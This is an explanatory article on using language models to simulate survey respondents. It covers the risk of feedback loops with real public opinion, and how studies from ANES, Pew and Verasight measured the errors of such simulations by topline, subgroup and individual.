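# Feedback loops when language models simulate and shape public opinion

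## How simulated opinion and real opinion can affect each other

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Researchers, pollsters and political campaigns have recently begun using these models to answer survey questions in place of people. The user gives the model a persona, a short description of someone's age, party, region and so on, and asks how that person would answer. Each persona that answers is called a simulated respondent, and a set of them is called a silicon sample. A simulated respondent built from one real person's earlier answers or interview is called a digital twin.

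The language models used to simulate public opinion also advise people, argue with them and write text for them, so they can change the opinions that surveys measure. This could create a feedback loop, in which a model's estimate of public opinion changes that opinion and the changed opinion becomes input to the next estimate.

### What a poll measures

Keeter's *Polling course overview*, an introduction from the American research organisation Pew Research Center, describes a typical poll as interviews with people who together represent a larger population, such as all adults in the United States. The pollster asks everyone the same questions in the same way and tallies the answers. Careful pollsters draw telephone numbers or addresses at random, which gives nearly everybody a known chance of selection. Some groups still answer less often than others, so pollsters weight the results. If people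 without a college degree are scarcer among the respondents than in the population, each of their answers counts for more.

Even a perfect random sample differs a little from the public, because chance decides who is in it. This difference is called sampling error. For a share *p* of the public and a sample of *n* people, its typical size is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question that splits the public 60 to 40, where the typical error is 4.9 percentage points with 100 respondents and half that with 400. The margin of error that pollsters report is roughly twice the typical error, which is wide enough to contain the true value in about 95 samples out of 100. The margin grows quickly as groups get smaller. In Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey sample sizes and margins of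 error* (2026), it was 1.8 points for all 5,511 respondents, 5.5 points for the 554 Black adults among them and 8.5 points for the 230 Asian adults.

Besides sampling error, polls are uncertain because people who never answer may differ from those who do, and because some voters decide late. *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, an analysis of 10,443 American general-election polls from 1998 to 2025, estimates that when a poll reports a margin of error of 3 points, the real uncertainty is close to 6.

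### Why 50,000 simulated answers add nothing new

A silicon sample has a random part too, since a model can answer differently from one persona or one run to the next. That part shrinks as the number of simulated respondents grows, just as it does with people. The difference lies in where the average settles. A growing random sample of people who all answer closes in on the public's view, whereas a growing silicon sample closes in on the model's own average answer, wherever that happens to lie. If the model's average is *m*, the true share is *p* and there are *N* independent simulated answers, the expected squared error is

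(*m* − *p*)² + *m*(1 − *m*)/*N*.

Only the second term depends on *N*. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which the true share is 40 percent and the model averages 60. The confidence interval, the range that ought to contain the true value, excludes 40 percent once the sample reaches about 18 simulated respondents. If we extend the arithmetic, 500 answers leave a random error of about 2.2 points and 50,000 leave about 0.2, but the gap stays at 20 points. The larger sample would yield an interval from roughly 59.6 to 60.4 percent, which is narrower than almost any poll's but excludes the true share.

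Adding simulated respondents helps just as little in practice. When Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) raised the number from 500 to 5,000 in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the average error fell from 6.8 to 6.7 points. They did the work for Verasight, which sells surveys of people and so has an interest in the answer, but the algebra gives the same result.

The model's average can still be informative, because its training text includes old polls and much other writing about what people think. Bang and colleagues count a simulator as worth *r* respondents if its mean squared error, over many questions, equals that of a sample of *r* people picked at random. The best of their sixteen models was worth 23 respondents on 961 questions from older surveys, and 49 on 250 questions from polls conducted after the models were trained. Pooling all sixteen models raised these figures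 only to 25 and 50, because the models share most of their mistakes. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they are right. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93 percent of the time.

### Measuring opinion and predicting it

Predicting an election doesn't require talking to voters. Recht (2026) points out in *Frontiers in Making up People* that many experts forecast elections from economic growth, incumbency and the president's approval rating. A measurement, by contrast, must refer to something that exists now and can be quantified. Morris and colleagues make the same distinction when they call simulated answers "predictions, not measurements". The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the main professional body in the field, has written this distinction into its rules. Under *The Code of Professional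 Ethics and Practices* (2026), respondents are human beings, and researchers should not use the words "poll" or "survey" for AI-generated data.

Polls of real people also depend on modeling, which blurs the line between real and simulated opinion. The polling analyst G. Elliott Morris argues in his newsletter, Strength In Numbers (2026), that "all polls are models now". Pew's telephone response rate fell from 36 percent in 1997 to 6 percent in 2018, and pollsters have relied increasingly on statistical adjustment to make up for the missing people. When Morris reweighted the newsletter's own 2026 polls using several defensible assumptions about how many Americans belong to each party, the Democratic lead in voting intentions for Congress ranged from 7.1 to 9.2 points, even though the interviews were the same. Recht goes further and asks what the percentage of people who agree with a statement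 represents.

Polls and simulations can both involve a model, but only a poll's figure includes people's current answers. If a scandal breaks on Monday, the people a pollster interviews on Tuesday can report a changed view, and the result will move, even if the weighting is crude. A simulated result moves only if news of the scandal reaches the model through its training text or prompt, and even then the result is a guess about the reaction.

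### The loop and two further routes

Morris stated the worry in FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026), which explains why FiftyPlusOne, a website that combines polls into averages, leaves simulated ones out. If simulations draw on polls and polls draw on simulations, Morris wrote, we enter "a feedback loop where actual public opinion ends up lost". Spelled out in full, the loop has four steps:

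1. A model estimates opinion from earlier polls and other text.
2. Somebody publishes the estimate or acts on it. A news outlet may report it as the public's view, or a campaign may choose its message by it.
3. People, parties or journalists respond. Some voters may shift towards the side that appears to be ahead (the bandwagon effect) or towards the side that appears to be behind (the underdog effect), and a party may drop a policy that looks unpopular.
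4. Later surveys and later text record the changed opinion, and the next model learns from them.

The third step can happen even if ordinary voters never see the number. For *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed Jennifer Stromer-Galley, a professor of information studies at Syracuse University who has followed campaign technology since 1996. She is concerned about political elites who ask AI what the public thinks and then reflect the answer back to the public, which would give people's shared picture of reality an artificial core. The idea that polls can change the voter opinion they measure is much older than language models. Some countries ban publishing polls just before an election for that reason, though Keeter calls the evidence for such effects "mixed and complicated".

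Morris's version of the loop can also skip the third step, because a published figure can enter the material that the next model uses without first changing anyone's mind. Something close to this happened in the autumn of 2026. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) describes how a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted to fabricating survey data after several major aggregators had picked up its numbers. The invented numbers had also appeared in AI platforms' answers about 15 midterm races.

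Averaging many polls normally reduces the effect of a bad one, because pollsters make different choices and so make partly different mistakes, which tend to cancel. Simulations based on the same models and the same old polls are biased in the same direction, so an average that includes several of them is biased that way too.

Two other routes connect models with measured opinion without a simulated poll. One is direct persuasion, in which a person discusses an election or a policy with a chatbot, changes their view and later reports the new view to a pollster. The survey accurately records the respondent's sincere opinion, but a model helped form that opinion.

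Language models can also change the record of public opinion without changing opinion itself, when a program fills in a questionnaire or a respondent lets a chatbot write the answers. *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026) describes this as a growing threat to the polling industry, one that can affect even pollsters who, like Pew, never simulate opinion themselves. It can also affect tests of simulation, because researchers check simulated answers against a benchmark survey of people. If similar models wrote some of the answers in that survey, the simulation may seem more accurate than it is.

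### Three claims that need different evidence

Warnings about feedback usually combine three claims: that the simulation is wrong, that it influences people, and that this influence feeds back into the simulation and grows. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others.

Researchers can test whether a simulation is wrong by comparing it with a benchmark survey or an election result. To test whether it influences people, they need experiments that randomly choose which participants see the simulated figure. The figure's accuracy is a poor guide to its influence, because even a correct figure can sway voters, and a wildly wrong one has no effect if nobody reads it.

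Growth is the hardest of the three to establish, because the shift in opinion has to appear in later data, a later model has to pick it up, and the next shift has to be at least as large as the last. Suppose a 5-point error in a published figure moves opinion by half a point, and the next published figure is off by only that half point. If people respond in the same proportion, opinion moves by a twentieth of a point in the second round, and the effect keeps shrinking.

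The claims can also interfere with each other, because a forecast that shifts opinion towards what it predicted will look accurate when checked afterwards.

### How researchers measure the error

Mercer and Lau (2023), in *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, define error as the estimate minus the benchmark. Donald Trump won 47 percent of the vote in 2020, so a survey estimate of 42 percent had an error of −5 points and an absolute error of 5 points. They add that even benchmarks from high-quality government data are only the best available approximations to the truth.

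Two measures of error appear throughout the research. The mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, ignoring their direction. The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error, which gives large misses more weight. Subgroup error is the gap between simulated and human results within one group, while the topline is the result for the whole population. The invented figures below show the percentage who support a policy in four age groups, each a quarter of the public.

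| Group | Benchmark survey | Simulation | Error | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 65 | 79 | +14 | 14 | 196 |
| 30–44 | 55 | 57 | +2 | 2 | 4 |
| 45–64 | 45 | 41 | −4 | 4 | 16 |
| 65 and over | 35 | 23 | −12 | 12 | 144 |
| Topline | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The topline is exactly right, but across the four groups the mean absolute error is 32/4 = 8 points and the root-mean-square error is √(360/4), or about 9.5. The simulation overstates support among the young and understates it among the old, and these errors cancel in the total. If it had overstated support by 8 points in every group, the mean absolute error would still be 8, but the topline would be 8 points too high.

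The size of a reported error depends on what a study averages over and in what units. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points for simulated data in 14 races, against 6.4 for polling averages. These are errors in the margin between two candidates, which run larger than errors in shares because one point of support moving from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two. A second poll would not reproduce the first exactly, so a simulation should not be held to a standard of zero error. Morris and colleagues therefore drew 100 random samples of 1,000 people from their human data and used the average error of those samples as a floor.

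Errors that cancel out, like those in the table, also occur in real tests. Morris and colleagues found an average error of 6.6 points in the overall results, but 10.4 among independents, 11.7 among Republicans and 13.8 among Democrats. Their simulation made partisans too moderate by pulling both parties towards an even split. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith and five colleagues at Pew (2026) found that simulated respondents instead exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. Either distortion can leave the overall result looking accurate.

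Surveys of people are also less accurate for some subgroups. Mercer and Lau found that samples of online volunteers were off by an average of 11.2 points for adults under 30 and 6.4 points for all adults on the same questions. Much of the error for younger adults came from people who answered "yes" to nearly everything. Panels recruited at random were off by only 3.6 points for the same age group. A pollster can improve a weak subgroup estimate by recruiting better or interviewing more people, but generating more simulated 20-year-olds from the same model does not reduce the error.

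## Simulating respondents to the American National Election Studies

The American National Election Studies (ANES) are academic surveys of Americans' backgrounds, political attitudes and votes. Because they record so much about each person, researchers can use them to test simulated respondents. A researcher describes a real respondent to a language model without saying how that person voted, then compares the vote the model predicts with the one the person reported.

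Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, ran this test on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The journal *Political Analysis* published the study in 2023. GPT-3 is long out of date, but researchers still build silicon samples in much the same way and disagree about what the study showed.

### From a real voter to a simulated one

The researchers started with up to ten facts about each respondent: race or ethnicity, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance, whether they discussed politics with family and friends, how the American flag made them feel, and state of residence. (The last two were not available for 2020.) They turned the facts into a short first-person text. One persona was a white 29-year-old man from Louisiana who attended church and called himself a strong Republican. The text ended with the unfinished sentence "In the 2016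 presidential election, I voted for".

GPT-3 assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The researchers added up the probabilities of words that indicated a vote for Donald Trump, such as "Trump", "Donald" and "Republican", did the same for Hillary Clinton, and ignored all other words. Trump received 96 percent of the combined probability for the man from Louisiana, and 10 percent for a Black 58-year-old from New York who called himself a strong Democrat. The researchers counted any share above 50 percent as a Republican vote and compared each predicted vote with the one the person had reported.

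Taking the personas from ANES also deals with a problem in GPT-3's training text. People who write online are not a cross-section of voters, so a model without a persona reflects the wrong mix of people. If *V* is a vote and *B* a set of background traits, the overall share of a vote is

P(*V*) = Σ P(*V* | *B*) × P(*B*),

with the sum running over all backgrounds. The researchers took P(*B*), the mix of people, from ANES and only P(*V* | *B*), the vote of a given kind of person, from GPT-3. This step corrects who is in the sample. It cannot correct a mistake about how a given kind of person votes.

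Argyle and colleagues looked for what they called "algorithmic fidelity", or how closely the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in many different groups of people. A model with this property should meet four criteria: readers cannot tell its text from human text, they can infer the persona's traits from that text, its answers follow naturally from the persona, and its answers relate to one another as people's do. The researchers set no numerical threshold and asked instead for repeated evidence across topics, measures and groups.

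### What GPT-3 got right

The table shows the results for three elections, counting only votes for the two main parties.

| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican share among ANES respondents (%) | 40.4 | 47.7 | 41.2 |
| Republican share according to GPT-3 (%) | 39.1 | 43.2 | 47.2 |
| Topline error (points) | −1.3 | −4.5 | +6.0 |
| Individual votes matched (%) | 85 | 87 | 89 |
| Matched among strong partisans (%) | 97 | 97 | 97 |
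| Matched among independents (%) | 59 | 62 | 53 |

This was a good result for a model not trained for the task. The 2020 figures are especially interesting because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so the model could not have learned the outcome.

However, much of the success came from easy cases, such as people who call themselves strong Republicans, whose votes can be predicted fairly well without a language model. For independents who lean towards neither party, GPT-3 did little better than chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.77 for the whole 2020 sample and 0.02 for these independents. The table also shows that the topline can become less accurate as individual agreement improves. Agreement rose from 85 to 89 percent over the three elections, while the topline error grew from 1.3 to 6 points.

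Two further tests went beyond votes. In one, 2,873 people read lists of words describing Democrats or Republicans, some written by survey respondents and some by GPT-3. They thought a person had written 61.7 percent of the respondents' lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's lists.

In the other test, the researchers gave GPT-3 all but one of a respondent's answers to a set of questions and had it supply the missing one. They then measured the association between each pair of answers with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (one answer determines the other). The human and simulated values differed by an average of 0.026, which the researchers described as a stunning correspondence. But positive and negative differences cancel in that average. If we ignore the signs, the 110 differences in the study's supplementary tables average about 0.055. GPT-3 generally made relationships between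 answers too weak, and some nearly disappeared. Ideology and church attendance had a V of 0.28 among people, but only 0.07 when GPT-3 supplied the church attendance.

The word-list test cost $29, and the study concluded that researchers could use silicon samples to explore hypotheses and try out question wordings before paying for human respondents.

### Feelings towards groups

Bisbee and colleagues (2024) used the same survey series to test ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo on harder questions. ANES respondents rate groups such as Republicans, Muslims or women on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The researchers told the model to take on the persona of each of 7,530 people who had answered in 2016 or 2020. They simulated each person 30 times and collected ratings of 16 groups, for a total of 3,614,400 ratings.

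The simulated respondents ranked the groups in roughly the same order as people did, and every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the human one. That is a loose test, because individual ratings vary widely and so the standard deviation is large. Within the parties, the simulated averages were off by 10 to 20 degrees. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, and simulated Republicans were also too extreme. The simulation therefore overstated how much Americans dislike each other.

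The simulated ratings also varied too little from one respondent to the next, which matters to anyone who uses them to plan a real survey. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether hostility between the parties has grown since 2012, when partisans rated their own party 47.4 degrees warmer than the other on average. The number of people needed depends on the size of the change, *d*, and on the spread of individual answers, *s*. For a 99 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual level of significance, it is roughly

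*n* = (4.29 × *s*/*d*)².

In the ANES data, the change was 7.8 degrees and the spread was 31.4, so the researcher needs about 300 people. ChatGPT's ratings showed a larger change, 12.5 degrees, and a smaller spread, 16.1, so Bisbee and colleagues calculated from them that 33 people would be enough. With the ANES change and spread, a survey of 33 people would fail to detect the change about two times out of three.

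Political scientists often care less about averages than about which traits go with which opinions. They estimate this with regressions, which show how an opinion differs with one trait, such as age, when the other traits stay the same. Bisbee and colleagues ran identical regressions on the human and simulated ratings. Of the simulated estimates, 48 percent differed significantly from the human ones, and 32 percent of those, or about 15 percent of all the estimates, had the opposite sign.

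A persona with only political traits did about as well as the full one, while a persona with only demographic traits did much worse on politically charged groups. So most of the useful information came from the person's stated politics, which a pollster would have to ask about.

Finally, the researchers submitted one simple prompt, with the same personas and question, in April, June and July 2023. The June ratings were close to those from April. OpenAI updated the model on 25 June, and in July the coldest ratings were clearly warmer, while the warmest had fallen a little. Somebody tracking simulated opinion over those months could have mistaken a software update for a change in public opinion.

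### Which opinions a model gives by default

A persona has to shift a model away from the answers it gives by default. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) measured those default answers. They asked nine models 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and compared the answers with those of the American public and of 60 groups within it.

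Their score accounts for the order of the answers. They computed the Wasserstein distance *W*, the average number of steps that answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. With *N* answer options, the score for a question is 1 − *W*/(*N* − 1). If every respondent chose "a great deal" on a four-point scale and the model always chose the next option, the score would be 2/3. If the model always chose "not at all", at the far end, the score would be 0. On most topics, the models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree on climate change.

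Some of the nine models were base models, which had learned only from text, and others had been trained further with human feedback. This further training, a form of post-training, makes a model more helpful in conversation, but it also changed whose opinions the models reflected. OpenAI's base model davinci was about equally close to very conservative and very liberal respondents, with scores of 0.772 and 0.768. Text-davinci-003, which had received human feedback, scored 0.661 and 0.711, meaning it was further from both groups, especially conservatives. It also tended to give only a group's dominant view, and in one case put approval of Joe Biden above 99 percent. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually brought its answers closer to that group's, but only modestly. All nine models represented some groups poorly, including people over 65, Mormons and widowed people.

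Some apparent opinions may mostly reflect a preference for the answer labelled "A". In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked models multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Every model favoured whichever answer was labelled "A". Suppose a model picks "A" 70 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question, whatever "A" stands for. It will seem to favour whichever answer is listed first, but averaging the two orders gives an even split. Similarly, the base models' answers became almost uniform once the researchers averaged over all the answer orders.

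An even split can still score well, since it is only five points off if the public divides 55 to 45. High agreement is therefore weak evidence of accuracy unless a study also reports how well an even spread would have scored. The letter problem does not undermine all the earlier work, since Santurkar and colleagues got similar results when they reordered the answers, and GPT-3 completed the ANES voting sentence with a name rather than a letter.

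### How newer models compare

In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) looked for improvement across models ranging from small ones that run on a laptop to commercial ones such as Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 mini. The study is still a draft, and the number of models differs between its abstract (18) and its tables (about 30). The personas came from more than 17,000 participants in the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, another large academic survey, and the questions covered 30 policies.

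The best models matched 72 percent of individual answers. That figure has to be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the majority position. Shor and colleagues therefore report the proportionate reduction in error, (*E*₁ − *E*₂)/*E*₁, where *E*₁ is the number of mistakes from guessing the majority and *E*₂ is the number the model makes. The best value was 0.35, which implies that guessing the majority was right about 57 percent of the time and that the best models made roughly a third fewer mistakes.

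Overall estimates became more accurate, but subgroup estimates did not. The table gives the median error across the 30 policies, in percentage points, for an old model and a much newer one.

| Model | Topline | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.9 | 10.4 | 11.2 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7 | 20.0 | 13.6 | 33.3 |

Gemini 3 Flash was closer on the whole population but further off within every party. Almost all the models did worst on Republicans. Most of them were small or inexpensive versions, so these results do not show what the largest models can do, but they show that a newer model's overall estimate can improve because its errors within the parties offset each other.

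Shor and colleagues also conclude that accuracy falls sharply for rare groups such as Black Republicans. Their figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo only partly support this. The median error was 27.3 points for Black Republicans and 28.8 for white Republicans, so party seems to have mattered more than rarity. Among Democrats, the error was larger for Black respondents (15.5 points) than for white respondents (9.1).

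In one last test, the researchers shuffled the order of traits in the persona 100 times for 200 respondents, keeping every word the same. On 13 of the 30 policies, the highest and lowest estimates of support were at least 10 points apart, and for one abortion question estimated support ranged from 21 to 41 percent. Some of this spread may come from the ordinary randomness of repeated runs, and the test used only GPT-3.5 Turbo.

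### Opinions that fit together too well

Someone who wants stricter gun laws is more likely than others to want higher taxes on the rich, but many people want only one of the two. Political scientists call the strength of such links between opinions "constraint". Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared answers from 28 models with those in the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, on 52 questions. They measured constraint partly by how much of the variation in all 52 answers a single dimension could explain. The simulated respondents showed substantially more constraint than people did. Their answers overemphasised the main dimension and lacked the weaker patterns that cut across it.

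Holding the persona's traits constant reduced constraint, the degree to which opinions on different issues go together, much more for the models than for people. The simulated opinions went together largely because the same few traits had produced all of them.

Suchecki and Florès (2026) measured this dependence in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They built 14,000 simulated respondents from real participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and put 15 attitude questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The traits in the personas explained 19 percent of the variation in the real participants' answers, compared with 62 percent in Gemini's and 47 percent in GPT-5-mini's.

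This helps to explain how a silicon sample can get averages right and individuals wrong. We can write a person's answer as

*y* = *f*(*x*) + *e*,

where *x* is the persona, *f*(*x*) is the average answer of people who fit it, and *e* is whatever makes this person different from them. Over a large group, the *e* terms cancel. A model that gives everyone *f*(*x*) will therefore have the right average and almost none of the differences between people with the same profile. The simulated answers did behave roughly like this. Their correlation with the estimated average for the profile was 0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini, but with the actual person it was only 0.28 and 0.26. Asking again did not bring the individual back, because the variation between runs amounted to just 12 percent of the human variation that the persona left unexplained. For this reason Suchecki and Florès advise against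 using such respondents as digital twins, though they still see a use for them in trying out questionnaires and comparing broad groups.

### Answering as a person or estimating a percentage

GPT-3 made the links between answers too weak, whereas the newer models make them too strong. A likely reason is that the original GPT-3 was a base model and most of its successors are post-trained. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 59 economic questions from Pew, using three open models that have both base and post-trained versions. In the emulation task, the model answered in free text as one participant after another, and the researchers added up the answers. In the estimation task, the model directly stated what percentage of a group would choose each option.

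The error measure was the total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the simulated distribution to match the human one. In emulation, it was 25 to 27 percent for the base models and 37 to 46 percent for the post-trained ones. The base models shrank the differences between groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, to about 70 percent of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them.

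The base models' advantage is smaller than it sounds, because an even spread over the four options would have had an error of 27 percent. They clearly beat the even spread on the Wasserstein distance, though, which penalizes near misses less than large ones. The scoring also used another language model to sort the free-text answers into categories, and its agreement with an expert was decent but far from perfect (a kappa of 0.66).

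When the models estimated percentages directly, the post-trained version did better in two of the three pairs and slightly worse in the third. Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger post-trained model, had the lowest error, at 14 percent. So a post-trained model may have fairly good information about the distribution of opinion and still fail to simulate a realistic set of respondents. A user who only wants a percentage may do better by asking for it than by simulating personas.

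### When a better match makes a worse sample

Developers of silicon samples often adjust the prompt until the simulated answers agree better with those of real individuals, but this can make the overall distribution worse. Suppose people with a certain profile split 60 to 40 in favour of a policy. A model that always answers "in favour" matches 60 percent of them but produces 100 percent support. A model that answers "in favour" at random six times out of ten gets the distribution right but matches only 52 percent of individuals on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

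Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement …*, observed a less extreme case of this conflict in practice. They gave GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash six traits for each of 340 respondents to the 2022 General Social Survey and asked about two attitudes to vaccines. They varied the style of the prompt and the place of party in the persona. When Claude predicted confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, a formal, survey-like prompt raised its agreement with individuals but moved its overall distribution further from the real one. This was the exception. Most of the prompt changes that clearly affected the distribution improved it, and the same formal prompt helped the other two models.

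The models' simulated opinions also differed from one another. Among the real respondents, 70 percent agreed that vaccines are safe, 26 percent neither agreed nor disagreed and 4 percent disagreed. All of GPT-5.4-mini's simulated respondents agreed, while 34 percent of Claude's disagreed. None of the three models put more than 5 percent in the neutral category.

Huang and Lee compared the models with an ordered logit, a simple statistical formula that predicts an answer on a scale from the same six traits. The formula matched individuals' answers better in four of the six combinations of model and question, and the other two were too close to call. The formula had an advantage because it was fitted to other respondents' answers to the same survey. The comparison still fairly reflects the choice a researcher faces, since anyone who has such answers can use them, either in such a formula or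 to correct the simulation.

The instability that Bisbee and colleagues found in 2023 also persists. When Huang and Lee reran the same prompt one or two months later, GPT-5.4-mini's distribution of answers on vaccine safety had moved closer to the human one, and Claude's had moved further away. The shifts were modest, and the researchers could not tell whether model updates or random variation between runs had caused them.

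### Memory, stereotypes and inference

A correct topline is not enough to tell how a model arrived at it. The title of the study by Shor and colleagues names three possibilities: the model may reproduce results from its training text (memory), give everyone the standard position of their party (stereotypes), or work out a plausible answer from the whole persona (inference). In the invented example below, 70 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans support a policy, and the population has equal numbers of each.

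| Source of the figures | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Everyone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of people | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Memory of a published total | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Party stereotypes | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Inference from the persona | 70 | 30 | 50 |

All three routes lead to 50 percent, but they would fail in different circumstances. If a scandal turned Republicans against the policy, the remembered figure would be out of date. If the parties were unequal in size, the stereotyped figure would be wrong. With 60 percent Democrats, for example, it would be 60 percent, when true support would be 54 percent. Only inference could handle a new question or an unusual combination of traits, and its success would depend on how accurately the model represented the people concerned.

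Memorization is the factor most directly relevant to the feedback loop. A model that reproduces a published total from memory repeats an old poll's result, including any errors, and a reader who mistakes it for a new measurement will count the same evidence twice.

Subgroup results can expose stereotypes, and the exaggerated party differences in several of these studies suggest that stereotyping is common. They are less useful for detecting memorization, because pollsters also publish results by party, age and race, and a model may have learned those. Shor and colleagues cannot rule out memorization. They chose the 2021 survey because they were reasonably sure that every model's training text reached that year, which makes the comparison fair but means that some models may have already seen the results.

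An out-of-sample test can rule out the possibility that a model remembers the particular result. GPT-3 passed one by matching 89 percent of the 2020 votes, but a rule that assigned every voter to their party's candidate would also have passed easily. Bang and colleagues' best model was equivalent to a larger number of human respondents on questions that pollsters asked after its training than on older ones. This is also evidence that memory is not the whole explanation, though the two sets of questions differed. A more demanding test would have the model predict contests in which party labels do not settle the answer, before anyone knows the result.

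## Comparing simulated respondents with real polls and election results in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, two American polling organisations tested how well simulated respondents could replace real ones. Pew Research Center compared digital twins with its own polling. Verasight simulated voters in 14 Senate races five weeks before the midterm elections, then compared its forecasts with the results.

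### Pew's digital twins

In *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (2026), Smith and colleagues gave language models profiles of survey participants and compared the simulated answers with those of high-quality polls. The questions included some on current topics and some on matters of fact. The study also examined how certain the simulated respondents claimed to be and how much the results depended on the choice of model. The simulated respondents estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

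Models have also simulated both groups poorly in other tests. Almost all the models that Shor and colleagues studied did worst on Republicans, and Morris and colleagues recall that Verasight's first simulation was off by about 15 points on average for opinion among Black and Hispanic respondents. This agreement suggests that Pew's result doesn't come from a peculiarity of its profiles.

Smith and colleagues also found that the twins made some answers look nearly universal. Such an error matters more than its size in points may suggest. If a simulation reports that 98 percent of the public holds a view when 75 percent does, the 23-point error reduces the estimated share of dissenters from one in four to one in fifty. A party that relied on the simulated figure would have little reason to consider them.

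Smith and colleagues write that measuring public opinion requires speaking to the public. Recht liked the study but wondered which of the two samples was right and whether we should trust an online panel. Randomly recruited panels have a record of fairly small errors against government statistics, and digital twins have no such record. Still, Recht's question is fair for any test that checks one survey against another. Comparing with an election avoids this problem because the benchmark is a count of votes.

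### Verasight's first three experiments

Verasight's election test followed a series of experiments that began in August 2025. For *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (2025), Morris and the company's data team turned the traits of 1,500 real respondents into personas and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, how each person would answer three questions. The model's estimate of President Trump's approval was off by about four points, only slightly more than one would expect from a second poll. But the model predicted that about 20 percent of the people who disapproved of Trump approved of him. If half the public disapproved, those errors alone would have moved the estimate by 10 points, so errors in the other direction must have offset most of them.

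Other models did worse. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes errors of 4 to 23 points on Trump's approval and voting intentions for Congress. The third question was whether to limit local zoning rules so that developers could build more homes. Few pollsters had asked it before, and the model put the wrong side in the lead.

Giving the model more information about each person did not reliably improve its estimates. In Verasight's *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, the researchers switched to GPT-5, asked it to reason step by step, and added each person's voting record and opinion of Trump's tariffs. The estimate of voting intentions for Congress improved, but the estimate of Trump's approval got worse, and the estimate of attitudes to immigration was off by 11.3 points. Morris and colleagues explain that an ordinary regression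 is fitted to survey data on how each trait relates to the answer, so adding a relevant trait usually improves it. A language model instead applies relationships it picked up from text, and an additional trait can make it put too much weight on one that does not hold.

The largest errors came from everyday subjects. For *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris and Leff invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, then put them to 2,000 American adults and a matching sample of simulated respondents. On 52 questions about health care, education, technology, politics and other topics, GPT-5.2 had a mean absolute error of 14.5 percentage points across 305 possible answers. The average share per answer was about 17 percent (52 × 100/305), so the average error was almost as large as the average share. Roughly 43 percent of the simulated answers would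 have to change to match the human distribution. Grief-Albert and colleagues found errors of a similar size when post-trained models answered as individuals.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

In their fourth experiment, published in June 2026, Morris and colleagues tried to build the strongest simulation they could, which they called THESEUS. They started with the records of 1,000 adult citizens from the American Community Survey, which include age, race, education, income and location but nothing about politics. They used about 15,000 interviews from Verasight's panel to estimate how such traits relate to party, ideology, 2024 vote, economic circumstances and news habits, then assigned each simulated person values for these as well. For each profile, GPT-5.4 assigned a probability to every possible answer to 16 questions. The researchers then weighted the answers as they would a poll.

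The average error of 6.6 points hides a sevenfold difference between the best and worst questions. To put the errors in perspective, we can ask how many randomly chosen people would produce the same typical error. For an answer that a share *p* of the public gives, the average absolute error of a random sample is about 0.8 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 0.64 × *p*(1 − *p*)/*e*²,

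where *e* is the error as a proportion. The last column assumes that *p* is 40 percent.

| Question | Error of THESEUS (points) | Random sample with the same typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for Congress, by party | 1.8 | 470 people |
| Trump's approval | 2.1 | 350 people |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 | 20 people |
| Deportation policy | 9.2 | 18 people |
| Voting for a third-party candidate | 10.1 | 15 people |
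| Federal budget | 11.0 | 13 people |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 | 9 people |

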